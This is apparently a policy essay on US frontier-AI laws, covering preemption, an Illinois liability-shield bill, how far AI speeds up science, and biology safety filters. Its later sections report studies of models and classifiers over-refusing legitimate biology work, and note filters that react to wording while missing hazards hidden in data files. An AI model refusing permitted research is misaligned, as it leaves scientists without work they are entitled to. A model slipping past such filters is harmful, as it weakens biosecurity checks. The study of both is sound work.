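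Everyday protections might suffer in two places. One is the clause that Nathan Calvin of Encode attacked for stopping states from suspending a model to avert a catastrophe. He also thinks the draft would take away state courts' general powers to protect the public by injunction (an order to stop doing something). This is compatible with Cimino's point about liability, because victims could still claim damages after an injury, but a state might not be able to have the model switched off beforehand. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked for roughly this kind of order. An order to withdraw a chatbot that was harming children would probably still be allowed under the child-protection exception, but this depends on wording that Anthropic has promised to revise.

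A state law that mixes subjects is also vulnerable. HB4705 would create one reporting system for incidents involving frontier models and chatbots. A federal clause that overrides state incident reporting could invalidate part of that system, while the exception for children would protect another part, and a court would have to decide where to divide it. Legislators who combine the two kinds of harm to win votes may make their protections against everyday harms easier to preempt.

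Proposals for broader preemption have come from people with little interest in catastrophe. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected would have covered bias, deepfakes and chatbots as well as frontier models, and Thierer's proposal to Congress would override state requirements for bias audits, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list the three states' frontier laws as its targets. Critics who fear for everyday protections therefore have more reason to worry about a general ban on state regulation than about a narrow law on catastrophic risk. The worst case for them would be a bargain in which Congress passed some disclosure rules for frontier models and in exchange overrode most state AI laws.

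### The Illinois liability bill

A state safety law can also take protections away. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) offers frontier developers a shield against lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February, and OpenAI supported it in April. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called this support a notable shift for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills.

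Under Section 10(a), a developer is not liable for "critical harms" from its frontier model if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer also counts as meeting the publication requirements if it agrees to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or signs a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or with computation that cost more than $100 million, so it would cover some models that SB 53 does not.

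The important word is "recklessly". Under ordinary law, an injured person can usually win by proving negligence, meaning that a company failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove because the company must have known of a serious risk and gone ahead anyway. Suppose a developer carelessly misreads a test result and releases the model, and a criminal uses it in an attack that kills hundreds of people. The victims' families could currently argue negligence, but SB 3444 would take away that argument as long as the developer had put its documents online.

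The shield applies only to critical harms, so it would not affect most claims about everyday harm. Someone defamed by a chatbot, or a family that loses a child after months of conversations with one, could still sue. Oddly, a company could be liable for carelessly injuring one person but not for carelessly injuring hundreds in a single disaster. The shield would also weaken a common argument for lighter regulation, that lawsuits make safety rules unnecessary.

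SB 3444 is the best illustration of what critics who prioritize present harms fear from the industry. The bill would have held developers less responsible for what their products do if they published a safety plan, the main instrument of the catastrophic-risk laws. DAIR had asked for both transparency and accountability, but the bill would have reduced accountability in exchange for transparency. Because the reduction applied to accountability for catastrophes, supporters of the frontier laws had at least as much reason to oppose it as these critics did.

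The bill stalled, and the legislature's record shows that the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 instead. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes duties close to those in California and New York, plus a yearly outside audit that no other state had required. The reporting and audit duties start in 2028. Like SB 53's safety duties, those in SB 315 give injured people no right to sue under the act itself. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks increasing transparency*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared the present state of AI to the "Wild Wild West" and said the aim was to have safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe.

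## How much AI is speeding up science

Innovation-focused groups often name faster research first among the benefits they say catastrophic-risk laws endanger. This claim is true only if AI is speeding up research and the laws hold back some of the gain. AI is already speeding up parts of science, but the gains vary enormously between fields, and only some of the tools behind them are frontier models.

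### What scientists report

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Nearly half used it every day.

Not all of that time turns into finished research. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

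OpenAI has published larger estimates. According to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), the company analysed 580,000 messages that 1,819 researchers had sent to a free version of ChatGPT for academics, and surveyed 251 scientists. The surveyed scientists estimated that research programming would take about three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas about twice as long. Almost all expected AI to speed up discovery, and about half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

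These are weak measures of speed. A scientist who reports saving seven hours has to guess how long the week's work would have taken without AI, and nobody can check the guess. The researchers in OpenAI's programme chose to join, so they are probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. About 45% of those surveyed also said they spent time checking or correcting AI's answers. Companies that sell AI ran or helped to run both studies, which is a reason to take the finding about backlogs, the least flattering to their products, more seriously than the rest.

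### Mathematics and computer science

The speed-up is easiest to see in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had put forward in 1991. The conjecture concerns how waves concentrate, and implies that they cannot stay extremely focused for long. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) notes that mathematicians had proved it for two spatial dimensions in 2019. The models proved it for every number of dimensions, and a day later the proof was available in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step.

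The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns the smallest volume a pencil can sweep through while pointing in every direction, and how that volume changes as the pencil gets thinner. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), mathematicians worked on the three-dimensional version for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025. A colleague called their proof "a once-in-a-century kind of result". AI proved the remaining cases less than two years later.

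In another of the year's surprises, an Anthropic model produced faster methods for two problems in theoretical computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points. The textbook methods take a number of steps proportional to *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for APSP. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

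Researchers had already shown how to convert both 3SUM and APSP into a problem about finding triangles in a network. A fast way to find the triangles would therefore also solve the other two quickly, which seemed a good reason to think that no such way existed. The new algorithm finds the triangles faster in one version of the problem, where one of the network's three parts is much smaller than the others. Combined with the earlier conversions, it also speeds up 3SUM, APSP and many related problems.

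The algorithm finds the triangles by multiplying two long, thin matrices (grids of numbers), computing only the entries of the product that it needs. It starts from a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the branches that don't contribute to those entries. Two leading specialists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had already tried something similar with other multiplication formulas, without success. Their attempt is useful evidence of what the model added, because it was close to the approach that worked.

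An Anthropic employee had told the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem, and it found the algorithm instead. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens (fragments of text). Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. An Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean.

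The discovery has almost no immediate practical benefit. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would cut the number of steps by less than 2%, and the method's fixed overheads far outweigh that saving. The exponents can probably be improved, and the bigger gain is knowing that a barrier many people believed in does not exist. But a legislator who counts this discovery as a benefit of AI should not count it the same way as a new medicine.

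Even in mathematics, people still have to understand what the models produce. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a late-October meeting at the Royal Society in London where mathematicians complained that AI labs were flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, but anyone who reads the paper to learn how the problem was solved may be studying a different argument.

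### Medicine

AI has made the first part of drug development much faster, though finding out whether a drug works in people takes years. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug for which AI chose the biological target and designed the molecule. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical work took 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. In a mid-stage trial reported in 2025, the drug improved lung capacity in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and larger doses had a larger effect. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger trials must confirm the result.

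The later stages are hardly any faster. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists typical durations of several months for a Phase 1 trial, which tests safety; up to two years for Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works; and one to four years for Phase 3, which tests it on hundreds or thousands of people. The company must also learn to manufacture the drug and wait for regulators to review it. As a rough illustration, suppose a drug takes three and a half years to reach the candidate stage and another eight to reach patients. If AI cuts two years from the first stage, the total falls by 17%, from eleven and a half years to nine and a half. Even if AI designed the drug instantly, the total would fall by only 30%.

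As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Some other AI drug candidates have failed in trials.

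Reducing failures in drug trials would probably help patients more than designing drugs faster. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October, says the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, yet regulators approve only around 12% of the drug candidates, a rate that has changed little in decades. There are some early signs of improvement at biotechnology companies built around AI, where 45% of drugs advance from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. If that difference lasted, about 50% more drugs would reach Phase 3. But the figure comes from limited data, and these companies may have chosen easier targets. In February, Singh judged that AI had not yet solved the problem of clinical success rates.

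Some companies now try to predict failures by simulating trials. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for six trials before the results were known, and got five right. This is promising but proves little, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine.

Spending on AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, according to a McKinsey report cited by Reuters, but it went mainly to tasks such as molecule design, where the technology already works best. The much larger totals that companies announce for partnerships are a poor guide to progress. Singh found that several deals worth more than $5 billion on paper included upfront payments of 2%, with the rest depending on later success.

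In the autumn of 2026, US health regulators announced measures to speed up clinical trials. If the measures work, they may bring medicines to patients sooner than another improvement in molecule design would. The catastrophic-risk laws do not prevent regulators from taking such measures.

Biology more broadly has the same bottleneck. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to reach a hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*. A scientist given that hypothesis would still have had to do the experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns that advances in AI do not automatically become scientific progress, because experimental validation remains slow and expensive. It finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data,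 such as structural biology and materials science.

### More papers and narrower science

Scientists who use AI publish far more, but their output may be a poor measure of how fast science advances. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared researchers who use AI tools with those who don't. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, the version in *Nature* covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who adopt AI publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. It also found that the range of topics scientists study shrinks by nearly 5% and researchers' engagement with one another's work falls by 22%.

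These are correlations, so they don't show that AI triples anyone's output. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner and would publish more anyway. The narrowing could also have another cause, since AI works best in subjects with plenty of data, and those may attract more people for other reasons. Still, the two findings fit together, because if a tool makes well-documented problems much easier, scientists under pressure to publish have good reason to choose them.

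AI writing tools may also be adding to the number of papers. Persuasion reports on a study in *Science* of more than two million preprints (papers posted before formal review), which found that scientists who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts. Complex prose used to be a sign that a journal would probably accept a paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign that the journal probably would not. Reviewers and readers therefore have to rely less on the quality of the writing and examine the research itself, which takes longer.

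In *Could AI slow science?*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they consider. They argue that speeding up production without removing the real obstacles is like adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the queue. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a good reason not to apply this argument to every field, because it settled a question that people had worked on for decades. But the argument is a fair warning against treating the number of papers as a measure of benefit.

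In a July 2026 test reported by R&D World, researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The scientists who had written the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. Two papers are a tiny sample and newer models may do better, but one would expect AI to do worse here than in mathematics, because no computer can check whether this kind of work is good.

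In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to answer the question much more directly. It reported large gains in materials discovery among industrial scientists who used AI. After an internal review, MIT stated on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence" in the data or in the truthfulness of the research. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) had already cited the paper and later added an editor's note. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence of a gain, although AI may still help materials scientists. The remaining evidence consists of surveys and correlations, which make it much harder to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

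### Which gains the laws could hold back

AI's best-known scientific successes mostly come from specialised tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein folding, which Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes as a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up many others. Stanford HAI's examples include Aardvark Weather, which replaces the whole numerical weather forecasting process. Like AlphaFold, such tools generally fall below the computing threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

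By contrast, OpenAI emphasised that its May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős came from a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported further results in fields including coding theory and lattice cryptography. The laws were written for the leading general-purpose models, which also provide much of the everyday help that scientists describe in surveys.

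This general help may become most of the benefit. Fengli Xu, one of Hao's co-authors, told Sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*) that he sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research, and few say yes. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80% to 90% say yes. A cheap general assistant could therefore help far more scientists than an excellent specialised tool, and would probably run on a model that the laws cover.

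The nonprofit FutureHouse built a system of AI agents called Robin, which proposed using a glaucoma drug to treat another common cause of blindness. Human researchers then ran the laboratory experiments. Building such a system on another developer's frontier model does not make a group a frontier developer, but the group could lose the use of its system if a government suspended that model.

Even when a law delays a frontier model, science loses only the extra help that model would have given scientists beyond the best available alternative, for as long as the delay lasts. That loss is the right figure to weigh against the law's benefits, rather than the total value of AI to science.

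Suppose that scientists save seven hours a week with current models, in line with Codreanu and colleagues' figure, and that a new model would raise this to eight. If a law delayed the new model by 90 days, each scientist would lose about 13 hours. Current models would still save them about 90 hours over that period, so an opponent who counted those 90 hours as the loss would overstate it sevenfold. SB 53 imposes no delay, so it causes no direct loss by this measure, though it could cause indirect losses if developers responded with safeguards that refused legitimate biology requests.

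Scientists could lose much more time under a FRONTIER Act suspension order. If they depended on one model and had no substitute, a 45-day order would lose each of them about 45 hours, using the same figure of seven hours saved a week. If they could switch to a rival that saved them six hours a week, each would lose between six and seven hours. The loss would therefore depend heavily on whether the government suspended one model or several, and on how easily a laboratory could move its work.

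A law's effect on scientific discovery also depends on whether it restricts internal use of models or only their public release. The 3SUM algorithm came from an internal research model, and OpenAI found the Erdős disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. A law that only delayed public release would not have stopped either discovery, although other mathematicians would have waited longer to use the models. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend internal use could have stopped both. Amodei's proposed waiting period would not have, because it covers only work on the next model.

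Delays matter less when something else is already holding up research. If a company has more promising molecules than it can afford to test, getting the next batch three months later may not delay any medicine. The growing backlogs that scientists report suggest that this is common. But there will be exceptions, and they could be serious. Suppose a new model would find a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, and the company could start trials at once. If the rest of the process took just as long, delaying the model by 90 days would mean about 25,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented.

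## Whether safeguards against biological weapons slow legitimate research

A law can slow research without removing any model from the market if developers respond with safeguards that block legitimate scientists. This is most likely in biology, where much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon is also used to make vaccines and drugs. Developers therefore filter biology requests, which causes some over-refusal (declining legitimate requests). SB 53 does not prescribe these filters, so each company decides what to block.

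### How a filter sorts biology requests

Dual-use knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and so does someone who wants to spread the disease. Both might ask a model the same question in the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the vaccine example and also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, said that anyone who wants AI to improve health has to expect possible misuse too.

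Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks whether a request or the model's answer belongs to a blocked category. A classifier can block something harmless (a false positive) or let something dangerous through (a false negative). Developers can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both takes clearer rules and better training data.

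Because dangerous requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter will block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous and that the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will block about 500 legitimate ones and at most one dangerous one, so at least about 99.8% of its blocks will be mistakes. Cutting the false-positive rate by 85%, to 0.75%, would reduce the mistaken blocks from 500 to 75. If only one request in a million were dangerous, the original filter would block about 50,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one it received.

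These figures are invented, and the ratio doesn't show whether the filter is worth having. If each block takes up ten minutes of a scientist's time, 500 blocks waste about 83 hours. That time is well worth losing to stop a would-be mass murderer, but hardly worth it if the same person can get the same answer from another company's model that afternoon.

An average can also mislead, because filters don't block people at random. One that reacts to virology will rarely bother a botanist but may block a vaccine researcher all day. Long tasks make this worse. An AI agent that works through 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a block, has a 64% chance of running into at least one. (Real blocks tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true figure would usually be lower.)

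### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant "uplift", meaning help the person could not find elsewhere. It expected the classifier to flag many harmless requests, but accepted this because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while its researchers refined it. This defence is reasonable because programmers got the new model early and biologists whose requests were diverted could still use a capable one.

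Users were not pleased. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that questions in some fields would go to an earlier model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and one observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. These complaints are good evidence of annoyance and of a commercial cost to Anthropic, but none of them identifies a piece of research that the filter delayed. (The US export order that also kept people from using Fable 5 that summer was a separate matter, and the government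 had lifted it by July, as DIGIT reported.)

On 7 August Anthropic announced a revised filter. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the filter's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe benign uses in detail, and retrained the filter on data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new filter correctly allows those requests, about 85% of the diversions at launch were unnecessary. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not state in the announcement how many it missed.

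Most of the gain went to patients, students and doctors, who could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. As a safety margin, the filter also blocks requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but said those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

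The next version, Fable 5.1, kept this restriction. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says the 85% reduction applied to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower description than the August post gave. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus, so Fable would not have answered most of a virologist's questions despite the reduction.

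How much she lost depends on how much better the restricted model is at her work than Opus. A protein-design test gives some idea of the difference. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters for vetted users. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with the field's usual 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory that needed ten working designs would have to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100.

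That comparison probably overstates the loss from the filter, since the blocked scientist would have used Opus 5 rather than the field's usual methods. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Anthropic got some of its earlier protein results from Opus models as well as a Mythos model. The filter still causes some loss, but only for a limited group of scientists and mostly in the early stages of drug development, which are not the slowest.

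### How often models refuse legitimate biology

Two tests published in 2026 measured over-refusal across many models and got very different results. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, used 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and sorted the questions into three groups:

- 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which models should withhold from all ordinary users;
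- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should discuss with verified scientists but not with the general public;
- 144 are harmless, although many of them touch on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

The team put every question ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the smallest share, 76.3%, and also refused the largest share of questions in the two riskier groups, 96.4%. The least cautious model refused only 5.6% of those riskier questions. Very strict models therefore turn away more legitimate questions, but the ones they wrongly refused were mostly borderline questions rather than ordinary biology.

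Between May and July 2026, the share of risky questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter in front of the model. It still answered nearly all the harmless ones. This is only one model, and it was not very cautious to begin with, but it is the best evidence that safety can improve without an equal loss of usefulness.

The other test's results were much bleaker. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole research tasks instead of single questions. They adapted 61 "routine" tasks from published studies. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 are "red-team" tasks, fictional projects that look like research but conceal a hazard the agent can discover only by analysing the attached data. The team tested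 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness (the software that lets it use files and tools), and ran every task three times.

The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks, which were legitimate, more often than the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. This gap widened as the work involved more dangerous organisms and required stricter laboratory containment, at least from biosafety level 1 to level 3.

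Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had reasoned about the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%. Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (the correlation was 0.91), so Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to wording. They can block a legitimate request because it mentions a pathogen, yet miss a hazard in a data file. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when performing them. This slight improvement rests on few cases because the filters had blocked many of the others.

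| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 52 models | 16 combinations of model and harness |
| Legitimate requests | 144 harmless questions | 61 tasks adapted from published research |
| Share refused | about 0–24% | 7–74% |
| Dangerous requests | 398 direct questions, including dual-use research | 46 tasks with a concealed hazard |
| Share refused | 6–96% | 1–62% |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams define a legitimate request differently. Marshall and colleagues used harmless questions that no model should refuse to answer for anyone. Wintermute and colleagues used real but routine research tasks with some dual-use potential, and they stress that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal agent would always accept. Many would probably fall into BioTIER's middle group, where refusing an unverified user counts as correct.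 Over-refusal is therefore rare for a student with a question about viruses and common for a virologist who wants an agent to analyse a virus. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a minority failure mode, which is true of the questions it tested but does not show how often agents refuse work like the virologist's.

Neither set of numbers measures lost research. A scientist who gets a refusal may switch to another model or do the analysis by hand, and nobody has counted the hours this takes. The best testimony comes from Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 "is one of frustration". Boyle helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, so his complaint is better read as the reason for the study than as independent support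 for it.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Wintermute and colleagues did not test Fable 5, and LatchBio later found that Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model so far for refusing hazardous requests and completing routine work.

### What the filters may prevent

The harm to research matters less if the filters prevent a biological attack, but there is much less evidence about whether they do. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 frontier models on biology prompts that differed only in their target and its level of risk. The paper calls it an open question whether conservative filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly impede legitimate work.

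The most detailed evidence so far from inside a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve used its models for research that could support biological weapons. One sought funding for work at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Another planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third used Claude to draft a grant application on the genes that orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, use to disable the body's defences. The other two worked on venoms and toxins.

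Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm, and all of the research could have had medical uses. It presents the cases as evidence that states of concern run significant dual-use programmes, not that an attack is imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, the report met some scepticism. Outsiders can do little to check the report because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

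The filters had a mixed record in these cases. They blocked the chikungunya application. They also kept the bird-flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help, and this is the clearest sign that a strict filter can reduce what a worrying project gets from AI. But Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, and the filters did little to impede the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, since the filter on those models is meant to keep novices from making known weapons and the toxin researchers were experts studying new compounds. The physician Céline Gounder wrote in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". This overstates what the filters did, because Anthropic banned the users after investigating, by which time several had received a good deal of help.

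None of the five used Fable 5, whose broader filter would probably have diverted most of this work, along with all the legitimate virology and toxicology that resembles it.

It is also unclear whether AI's help brings anyone closer to a weapon. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025. The AI made no statistically significant difference overall, although there were signs that it helped with individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Newer models are also far more capable, so the result is less reassuring about them.

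A filter on one company's model is also less useful if people can get similar help from other models. The least cautious model in BioTIER gave substantive answers to 95% of the risky questions, though nobody checked whether those answers were correct. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even the most cautious refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the open-weight ones. If that estimate is right, a strict filter mostly delays a determined person's access to a given level of help. A few months' delay with every new generation of models is useful, particularly if governments and companies use the time to strengthen other barriers, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. But supporters of strict filters should count that delay as worth much less than preventing access altogether.

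### Trusted access and the people it leaves out

Trusted access is a compromise in which a developer vets certain users and gives them capabilities that it withholds from the public. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such programmes. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends.

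In the base-rate example, if vetting reduced dangerous requests from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate would block about 500,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. That would be absurd, so the developer could sensibly loosen the filter for vetted users and rely more on knowing who they are and monitoring their accounts.

The programmes have been slow and narrow. Fable 5 came out in June, and Anthropic had enrolled only its first life scientists by late August. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic, which built the life-science programme in partnership with the US government, said it wanted to admit more domestic and international users as quickly as possible. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI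 reviews their governance and their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

These conditions favour large, rich institutions in the United States. Start-ups without compliance staff, independent researchers and university laboratories abroad will find them hard to meet. Scientists in a country where a dangerous virus circulates may have the most urgent reason to develop a vaccine against it but the least chance of qualifying for trusted access. Under the present arrangements, scientists who do not qualify face the same filter as the public.

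Vetting can't fully establish intent, either. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, so checking credentials alone would not have excluded them. Anthropic also cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. A developer therefore has to judge the institution and the government behind it as well as the person, and it needs government intelligence to do that well. This is a good reason to involve the US government, but access to the best research tools may then depend more on American foreign policy than on medical need.

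### Whether laws would tighten the filters

Gounder complains that there are "no legal guardrails" against this kind of misuse, which is nearly right as a description of the filters. Repealing SB 53 would not require Anthropic to let any virologists use Fable.

The law could still have an indirect effect. A developer that promises a strict biology filter in its safety framework and then fails to run it risks a penalty, but SB 53 has no penalty for refusing too many requests. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to block more, or might just as easily advise it to promise less.

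So far, the companies' behaviour suggests that the effect is small. California's SB 53 was in force when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August. Marshall and colleagues' repeat tests also suggest a small effect. Between May and July, the share of risky questions that models refused rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.8. SB 53 applied throughout, so it can't explain why the models moved in opposite directions, though it might still have made all of them somewhat stricter than they would otherwise have been. Marshall and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act is putting growing pressure on developers to formalise how they assess risk.

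Competition, however, gives developers a reason to loosen their filters. *RefusalBench* notes that leading developers now compete openly on how rarely they refuse legitimate requests, and Perla's customers were already looking elsewhere. Anthropic has a further reason, since it has started its own drug research and sees the life sciences as its biggest opportunity to do good.

A stronger law could change this balance. A developer that blocked too little would risk a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act, but one that wrongly refused 500 scientists would face no comparable sanction. Many companies would respond by choosing a filter like the one Fable 5 had in June. The bill's definition of acceptable mitigation mentions a model's anticipated benefits, so a verifier could count refused research against a company, but the definition doesn't require this.

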